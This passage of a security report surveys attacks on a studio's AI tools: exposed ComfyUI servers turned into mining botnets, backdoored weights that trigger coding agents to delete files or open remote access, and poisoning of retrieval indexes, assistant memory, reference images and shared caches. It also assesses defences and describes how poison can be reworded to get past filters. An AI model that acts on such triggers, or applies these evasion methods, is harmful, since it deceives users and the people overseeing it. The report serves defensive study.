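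A later campaign targeted ComfyUI installations that anyone could reach without a password, so it didn't depend on a user choosing a bad add-on. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes attack tools that the internet-scanning company found on an open server on 12 March 2026. The attacker was searching the address ranges of large cloud providers for exposed installations. Censys counted more than 1,000 such installations, after excluding decoys set up by security researchers.

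Some legitimate nodes run whatever Python code the user types into them, which is convenient on a private computer but lets any stranger run code on an open server. If the attacker's software found no such node, it added one using ComfyUI-Manager, a common tool for installing add-ons. In a later version of the attack, installing the node ran the malicious program.

Censys recovered the results of one scanning cycle, which covered about 6,400 addresses.

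| Result of the scan | Number |
|---|---|
| Working ComfyUI installations | 624 |
| Installations with ComfyUI-Manager | 359 |
| Installations that the software confirmed as vulnerable | 214 |
| Installations that already had an exploitable node | 80 |
| Successful attacks in the log | 97 |

About 1,000 is the number of exposed servers, not infected ones. The attacker's own log lists 97 successes, but some may have been decoys, since Censys says the attacker ran into many.

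The attacker wanted the servers' graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency and their internet connections to relay traffic. A version from April 2026 also reserved each Nvidia card for the miner, so no other program could use the card. A studio might first notice the infection when its server could no longer generate pictures.

Removing the mining program was not enough to end the infection. The software planted a fake node named "GPU Performance Monitor", which downloaded the malware again every six hours. It also altered the workflow that ComfyUI opens by default and erased the record of the workflows it had run. This was ordinary computer crime, not data poisoning, but someone with this much access could easily have replaced a style plugin or altered the training archive.

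### Weights that make an agent run code

The distinction between bad content and bad code is less clear when a language model can operate other software. A poisoned model that only writes text can at worst write something harmful, but if the studio lets it rename files and run commands, the text it produces can run as a command. Neither safetensors nor a virus scan would help, because the weights still contain no program.

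*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can trigger an attacker's code in coding agents. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with that study, reports a detailed experiment of this kind. It assumes an attacker who fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as an improvement. When the agent reads a trigger string while it works, for example in a file, the model issues a properly formatted request to run a command, and the surrounding software carries it out.

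The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3.5, with 4 and 9 billion weights, on records of solved programming tasks. For every poisoned record, they added a matching clean one without the trigger, so the model would learn to react only to the trigger. The malicious commands deleted the user's files, leaked everything the user typed into the terminal, or opened the computer to a remote attacker.

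The attack needed many poisoned records to work outside familiar tasks. On five unfamiliar software projects, it never succeeded with up to ten poisoned records for every 100 original ones. It succeeded 33% to 63% of the time with 25, and 84% to 95% of the time with 50. At 50, poisoned records made up a quarter of the training data, which also included their clean counterparts. Someone who slips a few records into another person's dataset would struggle to reach that share, but someone who publishes the finished model can use as many as they like.

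The attack also depended on the models stating in their reasoning that the trigger was present and that they would act on it. When Syros and colleagues removed these statements from the poisoned records, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. A user who read the reasoning could therefore notice the attack, though possibly only after the command had run.

Fine-tuning made both models worse at ordinary work, so the team followed it with a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. On one test of terminal work, the smaller model's score fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after fine-tuning, then rose to 35.6% after reinforcement learning. The attack's success rate also rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%. A user who compared this model with the original on that test would have had a reason to prefer the poisoned one. The larger model recovered less, beating its original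 score only on the terminal test, and only when the researchers left out runs that had exceeded the time limit.

An attacker can also plant such a command by editing a few weights directly, without retraining the model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues rewrote neurons that are almost always inactive in a finished language model. When the trigger appears, the first edited neuron forces the model to produce the first word or symbol of the attacker's command, the next neuron forces the second, and so on. In an 8-billion-weight model, they edited seven neurons out of more than 12,000, using 23 examples to fit the changes. The model then issued the command in 98.8% of triggered tests, and the researchers saw no accidental activations. On a 27-billion-weight model, the success rate was 51% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400, although the researchers describe that model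 as equally vulnerable. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code came up with the central idea on its own in February 2026.

Microsoft has not seen criminals use this technique, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). The company advises users to compare every model with the base model it supposedly came from, because honest fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while these edits make large changes to a few groups of weights. That comparison would probably miss the backdoor in the model that Syros and colleagues poisoned, because they planted it by fine-tuning with LoRA. A digital signature wouldn't expose it either, since a dishonest maker can sign a poisoned model as easily as a clean one. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), signatures and hashes don't by themselves establish that a model behaves safely.

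## How does false material reach an AI system through search, documents and reference images?

A studio with sound models can still publish a false claim, because its assistant writes from documents that other people supplied. An attacker only needs to place a text that the search will select in the document store or on the web.

### From a question to an answer

The retriever compares the embedding of a copywriter's question with those of the passages in the studio's brand store. It scores every passage $T_i$ against the question $Q$:

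$$S(Q,T_i)=\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T_i)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders, possibly the same program, that turn questions and passages into embeddings, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how close two embeddings are. The system puts the $k$ highest-scoring passages, often five, into the prompt. The score reflects only whether a passage is about the same thing as the question, so a false passage can score as high as a true one.

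Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derive two conditions for an attack from this procedure. The model sees only $k$ passages, so a planted passage that doesn't reach the top $k$ has no effect. If $s_k$ is the score of the $k$-th best genuine passage, a single planted passage $P$ needs $S(Q,P)>s_k$. It then has to persuade a model that may have read true passages as well. The chance that the attack succeeds is therefore

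$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{adopted}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

For example, a client guarantees its exterior paint for eight years, and a supplier with upload rights adds a sheet that lists fifteen. When a copywriter asks how long the guarantee lasts, the assistant retrieves the three highest-scoring passages. If the best genuine passages score 0.81, 0.77 and 0.70, the false sheet has to score above 0.70 to be included. A sheet that mentions the paint once in a list of thirty products might score too low, but one devoted to the paint's guarantee would probably score high enough. The model then receives the false sheet and the two best genuine passages. If neither genuine passage mentions the guarantee, nothing the model has retrieved contradicts the fifteen-year figure, and the claim goes into the advertisement.

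A text can meet one condition but not the other. Zou and colleagues compared several kinds of text on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. They planted five passages per question and let the retriever fetch five.

| Planted text | Planted passages that the retriever fetched | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
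| Random characters optimised for the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| A command to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| A false claim alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by a false claim | 96% | 97% |

The false claim alone did fairly well because one or two of its five copies often got through, and that could be enough.

### Five planted passages, then one

The attacker in these experiments couldn't read the document store or query the retriever or the model. With five planted passages per question, the attack on Google's PaLM 2 succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. The collections for these datasets hold between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages. Seven other models gave similar results. But the prompt had room for only five passages, and on Natural Questions the planted ones took 4.8 of those places on average, so the model rarely saw a true passage.

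*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that planting so many passages takes a lot of effort, and limits the attacker to one per question. That passage describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current, which exploits models' difficulty in recognising outdated documents. In *One Shot Dominance* (2025), the single document presents a complete chain of evidence and refers to authorities in the field. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in a story that acknowledges the old answer, invents events that overturned it and names institutions that supposedly agree.

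Lu and colleagues compared the methods on four small open models, planting one document per question. On Natural Questions, the original PoisonedRAG method succeeded only 30% to 46% of the time, compared with 80% to 83% for the chain of evidence and 86% to 91% for the invented story. On MS MARCO, PoisonedRAG succeeded 34% to 43% of the time, the chain of evidence 53% to 61%, and the invented story 61% to 63%.

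These figures come from tiny collections. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed at most 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones, so nearly half of what the retriever could find was false. The MS MARCO index had 9,139 genuine passages, and the retriever fetched a planted document for only 66% of questions. The attack succeeded on 61% to 63% of questions, so it nearly always worked once a planted document was retrieved. This suggests that retrieval becomes the attacker's main obstacle as a collection grows, while misleading the model stays easy.

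The ranking of the methods is less certain. On Natural Questions, the invented story succeeded against one model 88% of the time in the main test, but only 71% of the time against the same model in a second experiment with apparently the same settings. That 17-point gap is larger than any of the story's leads over its best rival, which ranged from 0 to 11 points.

### What reranking prevents

Many commercial systems search in two stages. A fast retriever picks perhaps 100 candidates by comparing embeddings, then a slower model, the reranker, reads each candidate together with the question and keeps the best five. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained rerankers on ordinary questions and passages, with no examples of attacks, and found that this alone stopped much of the poisoned text from older attacks. The next table shows their results on Natural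 Questions for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with five planted passages per question.

| Planted text | Success without a reranker | Success with a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| A command to give the false answer | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| The question followed by a false claim | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| A fixed template that calls the true answer outdated | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| The same template, reworded by a language model | 85.0% | 27.2% |
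| New attack, without access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| New attack, with access to the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% |

A retriever compares a numerical summary of the user's question with one of each candidate text, so pasting the question in front of an unrelated claim can raise that text's score. A reranker reads the words in context and can detect that the question and the claim don't fit together. The researchers also attached the user's question to every candidate before scoring, which removed the advantage of pasting it in.

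The new attack gets past the reranker by making the planted passage read like a good answer, which rerankers score highly. If the attacker can also run the reranker, software changes about 1% of the passage's characters to raise its score further. The attacker doesn't need the exact reranker in use, because passages tuned on one reranker still succeeded on another between 39% and 71% of the time on MS MARCO and HotpotQA. With a single planted passage, the attack succeeded 58.6% of the time on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS MARCO.

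Reranking therefore removes crude poisoned text with little downside, but it can't filter out well-written false text. The absolute numbers call for some caution because the system was weak even without an attack, answering only 37% of the Natural Questions correctly.

### How the tests differ from a live index

All these attackers knew the question in advance, and in several methods they copied it into the planted text. A real attacker has to guess the question, and a copywriter might ask for "three lines about durability" instead of the length of the guarantee. The researchers also chose questions with one short answer because those are easy to score. Success is harder to measure when the output is a paragraph of advertising copy.

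The number of true passages also matters, because a system retrieves only a few passages and a well-known fact appears on thousands of web pages that could be retrieved instead of the planted one. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) adds expanded versions of five common question sets, in which more passages close to the question give the correct answer. Lu and colleagues also tried up to 100,000 genuine passages for HotpotQA, only 2% of the full collection. Public search engines have further obstacles that none of these indexes had, such as checks on a site's reputation.

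Most of these differences make the tests a poor guide to attacks on the open web, but they matter less for the studio's store of brand documents. With a few hundred documents, it is as small as the indexes that Lu and colleagues used, and it may have only one sheet that covers a product's guarantee. An attacker's main difficulty there is getting permission to upload.

### When the document store is the open web

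Anyone can publish false material on the web, but a page has to rank highly in a search to reach an AI system. The best-studied attempt to exploit open publishing is the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites that republish pro-Russian stories in bulk. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers concluded that their real audience is AI systems. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread between 2022 and 2025, The Decoder reported. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini used the network's material in answers without mentioning its links to Russia.

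*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit from April 2025, reached a different conclusion after testers in Britain and Switzerland repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions. Later tests covered sources other than the Pravda network. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers false claims in general news. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, describes a test in which the British think tank Demos used articles from a fake human-rights organisation. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used stories spread by Russia, China and Iran.

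| Test | Systems and material | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots, 15 Pravda stories | Repeating the false claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 13 questions on Pravda claims | Confirming the false claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 chatbots, 10 false claims in the news | Repeating the false claim | Over 28% |
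| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, 2026 | 5 models, 50 claims from one outlet | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 chatbots, 30 questions on 15 stories | Any answer short of a clear debunking | About 25% |

These rates don't form a trend, because the tests used different questions and definitions. The Demos test included models that few people still use, and OpenAI replied that it had already retired its model in the test. A further 31% of the Demos answers discussed the topic without mentioning that their source was under sanctions. NPR still counted an answer as a failure if it repeated a false story and added a warning near the end.

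The widest gap is between the two tests of Pravda claims, conducted within weeks of each other. The April audit criticises NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones and failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. It also offers data voids as another explanation for the failures. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes a data void as a subject on which searches return few results from legitimate sources. Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, 14 responded to NewsGuard's narrow questions and 20 to questions the auditors had modelled on detailed stories, found only on Pravda sites, about biological laboratories. Only four of the 34 used the site to support a false claim.

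Data voids and deliberate manipulation can go together, although the audit presents them as alternatives. Someone who invents a detailed story creates a subject that no reliable source has covered, and then fills the gap. The auditors acknowledge that people can create voids artificially. Their results do weaken the stronger claim that the Pravda network has changed the models through their training data. If training were responsible, Pravda links should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

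NPR also found that false stories went unchallenged less often in the six chatbots' answers than on the first page of ordinary search results, but more often in the AI summaries above those results. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that questions like NPR's are rare and that many of the answers NPR counted as failures gave useful context.

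Chatbots did well in this test partly because fact-checkers had already written about the stories. A working paper cited by NPR found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when reliable sources are scarce, as they usually are for a small client's paint. The cat in a top hat that Google's AI Overviews presented as real was an extreme case, because no sensible source had written about it. A competitor's false page about a little-known product could benefit from the same lack of sources, and probably nobody would publish a rebuttal.

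A legitimate industry already teaches companies how to get into AI answers. The work, known as generative engine optimisation, includes writing pages for AI systems and editing content on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. The Demos researchers warn that others could easily adopt these methods to spread propaganda, though they don't accuse the industry of doing so. For the studio, the more common problem may be a rival's flattering page that is one-sided rather than false.

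The links in an AI answer help only if someone reads the linked pages. In a study that NPR describes, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

### How memory makes a bad page last

Some assistants save notes between conversations, such as a client's preferred tone or the name of its main product. Software adds the relevant notes to later prompts so the user doesn't have to repeat them. In their survey of retrieval security, Xu and colleagues group attacks on this memory with attacks on document stores, because in both cases the attacker plants a record that the system will look up later.

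A false note can get into an assistant's memory through a hidden instruction on a web page to remember something, which is prompt injection, or when the assistant reads a false claim and saves it as a useful fact. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, quotes David Kasabji of the security company Conscia, who says that the effect of a prompt injection usually ends with the conversation, but the assistant can act on a planted memory weeks later, in a conversation that the attacker has no part in.

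A simple example shows the difference. A competitor's page falsely calls the client's paint unsafe for nurseries, and the studio's assistant finds that page in 5% of its searches about paint. Without memory, about five in every hundred paint briefs go wrong. If the assistant saves the claim the first time it reads it and recalls it for every later paint brief, the chance that it has saved the claim after $n$ briefs is $1-0.95^n$. That chance passes 50% at the fourteenth brief and reaches 99% by the ninetieth. From the first reading on, every paint brief is at risk, even if the page has disappeared.

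The note is also harder to trace than the page. A search-based answer can link to its source, but a saved note may be just one sentence with no link. Repeating a suspicious request with memory switched off would show whether a note is responsible. Deleting the note would fix the fault, but copy the assistant has already written might still carry the claim back into the brand store, where the retriever could find it again.

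### Faint marks in reference images

An image editor takes both a picture and an instruction, so whoever supplies the picture can influence the result. In *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification*, Sun, Rajan and colleagues (2026) hid very faint logos in pictures and asked commercial editors to make ordinary changes. When asked to add a car to a picture containing a faint Mercedes-Benz star, the editors often added a car with a visible star.

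The researchers made the mark by slightly shifting the colour values inside the logo's outline. The result is a real picture of the logo in very low contrast, unlike the perturbations in Nightshade, so the attacker needs no access to the editor's weights. With a shift of 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drew the star in 45% of pictures when asked for a car, but in 3% when asked for a laptop. The background mattered even more, with a success rate for cars of 45% on plain backgrounds and 1% on detailed ones. Advertising images can be especially vulnerable because designers often leave empty space for text.

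A stronger mark works better but is easier to see. Volunteers missed 70% to 88% of the marks at a shift of 5, depending on the design, and 30% to 67% at a shift of 10. Among the pictures whose marks they missed at a shift of 5, the attacker's design appeared after editing 47 percentage points more often than in unmarked pictures.

Anyone who supplies reference pictures could add such a mark directly. Sun and colleagues also built a version for an attacker who never handles the victim's pictures. This attacker fine-tunes the open image model FLUX so that its images contain the faint mark, then publishes the fine-tuned model for others to download. The training starts with clearly visible marks and gradually fades them, because a model trained only on the faintest ones learns almost nothing about their shape.

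The poisoned models put the mark into 84% of their pictures. After a related edit by Gemini or GPT-5.1, the attacker's design was visible in 48% of all the pictures. Some would have shown it without the mark, since an editing model asked for a car will sometimes produce a Mercedes. The design appeared about 40 percentage points more often in pictures that contained the mark than in clean ones, so the mark caused it to appear in roughly a third of all the pictures (0.84 × 0.40). In 64% of the successful cases, volunteers hadn't noticed anything before the edit.

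The attacker can't choose the editing instruction, and these rates apply only to edits related to the hidden design. A hidden McDonald's logo, for example, has no effect unless someone asks for a restaurant or something similar. Resizing or screenshotting the picture weakened the effect but didn't reliably remove it. The studio's simplest precaution is to specify details that the attacker could otherwise influence, for example by asking for "an unbranded grey hatchback", although the researchers didn't test this.

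### Logos left in a shared cache

Two of the same researchers had earlier found a way for one customer of an image service to affect another's pictures. *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Sun, Jie and Liu, 2025; USENIX Security 2026) studies approximate caching, a technique that saves computing time. A diffusion model sets the layout of a picture in its first steps. An approximate cache stores the half-finished pictures from these steps, and when a new prompt is similar enough to an old one, the service starts from the saved version. In NIRVANA, a design from Adobe, this can skip up to half the steps.

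The layout, and sometimes objects, carry over from the earlier picture. In the researchers' demonstration, one user requested pictures that combined very rare words with a dog. A second user then sent prompts with the same rare words but no dog, and checked the results for one. By treating the dog's presence or absence as a 1 or a 0, the two could pass messages with 97.8% accuracy on FLUX.

An attacker who wants to plant a logo first has to learn what other customers ask for. The attacker can do this by timing the service, which finishes sooner when a prompt matches a saved picture. On a fast graphics card, skipping a tenth of the generation steps saved 0.92 seconds with FLUX. Results that start from the same saved picture also look alike, so the attacker can work out which test prompts matched the same one and reconstruct the original prompt. The reconstructions had an average similarity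 of 0.78 to the real prompts, where 1 is a perfect match. The attacker then submits a version of the popular prompt with a logo added, and customers whose prompts match the resulting saved picture can receive the logo without asking for it.

The attack requires only an ordinary customer account, and it doesn't poison the model or its training data. But it works only if the service uses an approximate cache that its customers share. The researchers built their own copy of Adobe's design on rented servers and didn't attack Adobe. A studio that runs its image model on its own computer shares no cache with strangers.

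When the researchers replayed real users' prompts, planted entries stayed in the cache for more than 44 hours. If a designer gets an unexplained logo and reruns the prompt, it may match the same entry and produce the logo again, which would look like a fault in the model. Substantially rewording the prompt or running it on another service is a better test.

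## Can poisoned documents be caught before the model uses them?

Many defences check the retrieved passages and drop suspicious ones before the model reads them. These defences leave the poisoned document in the collection, as *DenialRAG* (2026) points out, so they must catch it again each time a question retrieves it. Controlling who may add documents keeps some poisoned ones out, but this doesn't work on the open web. A false product sheet can be as fluent and relevant as a true one, so a filter needs some other sign of poisoning.

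### What filters look at

Odd wording is the easiest sign to measure. Some attacks add words chosen only to get a text retrieved, and these raise its perplexity. In *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025), unpoisoned text from Natural Questions had a perplexity of 143, and adding words optimised for one retriever raised it to 5,726. But documents with the user's question pasted in scored 119, and documents that a language model had rewritten to get them retrieved scored 74. A filter that flags high perplexity would be less likely to catch these two kinds than to flag genuine documents.

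Other filters look for passages that are too similar to each other. An attacker who plants five versions of one claim creates a tight cluster of embeddings. A system called TrustRAG tries to find and remove such clusters, but a single planted passage doesn't create one.

A filter can also check for contradictions between passages. A small language model compares the passages in pairs, and the filter keeps the largest group in which no two conflict. This favours the majority, so if three false sheets contradict one true sheet about a guarantee, the filter removes the true one.

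A pipeline can judge a document by its source rather than its wording. It might give more credit to a document from the client's own server than to one from a new supplier. This could stop a fluent falsehood, unless the attacker uses a trusted account. There is little evidence on how well this works. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found no published defence with both a trust score for each source and a defined way to update that score from feedback. In their tests, the source labels perfectly identified the poisoned documents, so they drew no conclusion about source trust.

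### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, limits what a poisoned passage can do without trying to identify it. The model answers the question once for each passage or small group of passages, without seeing the others, and software then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt only the answer from its own group.

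Suppose the studio's assistant retrieves ten passages about the client's exterior paint, and three are false sheets that give a fifteen-year guarantee. Of the seven genuine passages, five give eight years and two don't mention the guarantee. The model answers "I don't know" from those two, and eight years wins by five votes to three.

For a simple vote like this, the result is guaranteed if

$$n_1-n_2>k'$$

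where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up among the genuine passages, and $k'$ is the number of poisoned ones. Here the lead is five, which is more than three. But if the other two genuine passages were old sheets that said ten years, the lead would be only three. The attacker could then write "ten years" in all three false sheets and force a tie.

The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. It applies to particular questions and to a stated maximum number of poisoned passages, and it assumes that useful genuine passages outnumber the poisoned ones. It doesn't cover the retriever. It also can't show that the genuine passages are right, so five outdated sheets would determine the answer just as easily as five current ones. If only one sheet in the brand store contains the answer, a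 single false sheet removes the protection.

Xiang and colleagues mostly tested RobustRAG with one poisoned passage in ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, it answered 71% correctly without an attack and could guarantee a correct answer to 38% even with a poisoned passage. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly without an attack and could guarantee none. RobustRAG cut the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

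Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, got much worse results for RobustRAG when they planted five poisoned passages per question and retrieved five passages. With one model on HotpotQA, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 95% of the time against RobustRAG, compared with 97% without a defence. This doesn't contradict RobustRAG's guarantee, because most of the retrieved passages were poisoned. RobustRAG also reduced another model's accuracy on unpoisoned Natural Questions from 79% to 56%.

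### A shortcut in the tests

Filters often score almost perfectly in published tests, but Kumar and Sahaym suspected that the poisoned documents in those tests were too easy to recognise. PoisonedRAG's released code puts the exact target question in front of every planted passage, and genuine documents rarely contain a user's question word for word.

A review of 21 published evaluations of defences found that eight verifiably used poison containing the exact question. Another five used poison with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or the same text repeated up to ten times. Two used neither, and the published material on the remaining six wasn't enough to tell. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the setting the defence would use in practice, so readers can't tell how many good documents the defence blocked to get its result.

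Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's own passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still found 93% of them. The table shows how this affected several filters and a simple check for the question's exact words.

| What the filter looks at | Miss rate with the question | Miss rate without it | Good passages blocked, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd wording (perplexity) | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
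| Uneven wording and closeness to the question (RAGuard) | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| Similar passages (TrustRAG's first stage) | 0% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| Contradictions between passages | 93.5% | 86.6% | 38.8% |
| The question's exact words | 0% | 88.2% | 2.3% |

RAGuard, from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), was the best published filter that judges each passage by its content, but the simple word check beat it when the poisoned passages contained the question. The contradiction filter missed most of the poisoned passages and blocked more than a third of the good ones.

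TrustRAG held up much better because deleting the question still left five similar passages. But in a test with TrustRAG's released code and the question included, all five retrieved passages were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions. The filter removed every passage for 84 questions, which stopped the attack but left the model with no retrieved passages to answer from.

The experiments were small, with 40 test questions per collection and one main retriever. Kumar and Sahaym had to rebuild most of the filters, and in three of their four collections they generated the poison from published templates. Their RAGuard result comes from their own version of it, though they tested it with the attack's original passages. Their survey doesn't depend on these experiments.

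### Good ranking, bad decisions

Researchers often summarise a filter by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen poisoned document a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(\text{score of poisoned document}>\text{score of good document})$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. But in use, a filter has to block or pass each document, usually by comparing the document's score with a fixed threshold, and AUROC doesn't depend on where that threshold is.

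Suppose a filter blocks documents that score above 0.5, and poisoned documents score about 0.99 while good ones score below 0.1. The filter blocks every poisoned document and no good ones. Then the attacker changes the style of the poisoned documents, and their scores fall to 0.2. They still rank above all the good ones, so the AUROC is still 1, but the filter blocks none of them.

Kumar and Sahaym trained their own filter to detect poisoned passages. In their medical collection, the planted passages were much shorter than the genuine ones, so the filter learned to treat short documents as suspicious. When they padded the poison to a normal length with shuffled words from genuine documents, the filter's miss rate rose from 0% to 98.6%, though its AUROC fell only to 0.953. A threshold set to block 5% of good passages would still have missed 32.1% of the padded poison. After they retrained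 the filter without document length as an input, it missed only 2.6% of poison padded in the same way.

A better threshold can't help if the ranking fails. RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758 when the question was removed, so both its ranking and its decisions got worse. Kumar and Sahaym's strongest attack used real passages, edited to change only the target fact and matched to the usual length. On Natural Questions, their filter's AUROC dropped to 0.518, and the filter missed 94.8% of the poisoned passages. The retriever still found 86% of the poisoned passages. A rival who copies the client's product sheet and changes "eight years" to "fifteen" would be using much the same method.

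### Filtering a mostly clean collection

Suppose the brand store has 1,000 documents, five of them poisoned, and the studio runs a filter with a 20% miss rate and a 5% false-positive rate. The filter catches four of the poisoned documents but also blocks about 50 of the 995 good ones, so only 7% of what it blocks is poisoned. At RAGuard's rates from the test without the question, the filter would catch about one poisoned document and block about 61 good ones.

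The studio could check the blocked documents by hand, but a filter that runs on every question is harder to supervise. If the retriever fetches ten good passages and the filter has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking each one, it loses at least one in 40% of questions ($1-0.95^{10}$). The loss is often harmless, but the blocked passage may be the only one that states the guarantee. Also, 9% to 75% of the passages the filters examined in Kumar and Sahaym's tests were poisoned, probably a far higher share than a studio would see.

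The newest defences look less convincing by this standard than their headline results suggest. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, retrieve ten passages, group similar ones and remove the most suspicious group of at least three. Their score for a group $C$ is

$$S=\cos(q,\mu)\times\log(|C|+1)\times\frac{1}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where $q$ is the question's embedding, $\mu$ the centre of the group, $|C|$ its size, $\sigma$ the average distance from the centre and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Large, tight groups that match the question therefore get the highest scores.

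With five planted passages per question, GuardRAG removed 87% to 100% of the retrieved poison and at most 10% of the good passages. An attacker who knew the defence and spread the poison out succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without a defence. With no poison, GuardRAG still removed about one good passage in nine. When the good passages paraphrased one another, it removed 35.6% of them, and the system's accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. A brand store contains many such paraphrases, because brochures, product sheets and old advertisements repeat the client's claims. GuardRAG would also usually miss a single false sheet, because the sheet wouldn't belong to a group large enough to remove.

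Another detector also raises more false alarms when good passages agree. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for influential words that recur across the retrieved passages. It raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary unpoisoned questions, but on 39% when several good passages supported the same answer. The 39% figure comes from only 17 questions, each tried with three models.

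ShieldRAG gets a candidate answer from each passage, searches again for evidence about each candidate, and combines this evidence with the model's own knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested it against a mix of three types of attack, with five poisoned documents planted per question. On Natural Questions, attack success with a Llama model fell from 64% to 5%, while accuracy on unpoisoned data rose from 79% to 87%. When an attacker rewrote the poison to pass the filter, attack success on HotpotQA rose only from 20% to 27%.

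These are strong results, but the same model answered 81% of the Natural Questions correctly without any documents. It can't answer questions about a small client's guarantee from memory. The second search also leaves out the documents that produced the candidate answers, so it would exclude the only true sheet in the store. The main results give accuracy and attack success, but not how many good passages the filter discards.

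*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) describes a different defence from the RAGuard in the table, though Kumar worked on both this paper and *Ranking Is Not Deciding*. The model answers the question using all the passages, then answers it again for each passage with that passage left out. The software removes the passage whose absence changes the answer most or makes the model most certain. With five passages, the model has to produce six answers before the final one.

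No attack succeeded against this defence in the tests, but only 3% to 10% had succeeded without it. Some tests had as few as 33 questions open to attack, and zero successes in 33 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that two planted passages with the same false claim can defeat the method, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. They also say it can flag a good passage that contains a unique fact, which in the brand store could be the one true sheet about the guarantee.

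RAGPart, one of the two defences from Pathmanathan and colleagues, works inside the retriever. It divides each document into fragments, averages the embeddings of different combinations, searches using these averages and keeps the documents found most often. If two of a document's five fragments contain words planted to attract the retriever, nine of the ten possible sets of three fragments include at least one of them, but only three include both. Seven of the ten searches are therefore safe if averaging cancels the effect of a single bad fragment.

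This method works against irrelevant documents that an attacker has made retrievable by adding text, which is what the researchers tested. It can't stop a false statement that naturally matches the question, such as Pathmanathan and colleagues' example, "The capital of France is Berlin".

### From short answers to advertising copy

Software can count votes on the short answers that most of these tests use, but ten accurate drafts of an advertisement could have hardly a sentence in common. Even short answers can be hard to count, because simple voting would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers.

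Xiang and colleagues offer two alternatives to voting on whole answers. One counts the keywords in the separate answers and has the model write a new answer from the common keywords, without seeing the passages. They note that this can lose valuable information from longer texts. In advertising, the common keywords might be the product's name and "durable", while a selling point that appears in only one sheet would be lost.

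The other method combines the answers one token at a time. For each token, the software adds up the probabilities that the model gives with each passage. If the leading token is far enough ahead, the software adds it to the text. Otherwise it uses the token the model would produce without any documents. Xiang and colleagues used this method to write biographies with some guaranteed quality, so it can handle open-ended text. But if the passages disagree about the guarantee on the client's paint, a model that has no other information about the paint could fill in a plausible, made-up number.

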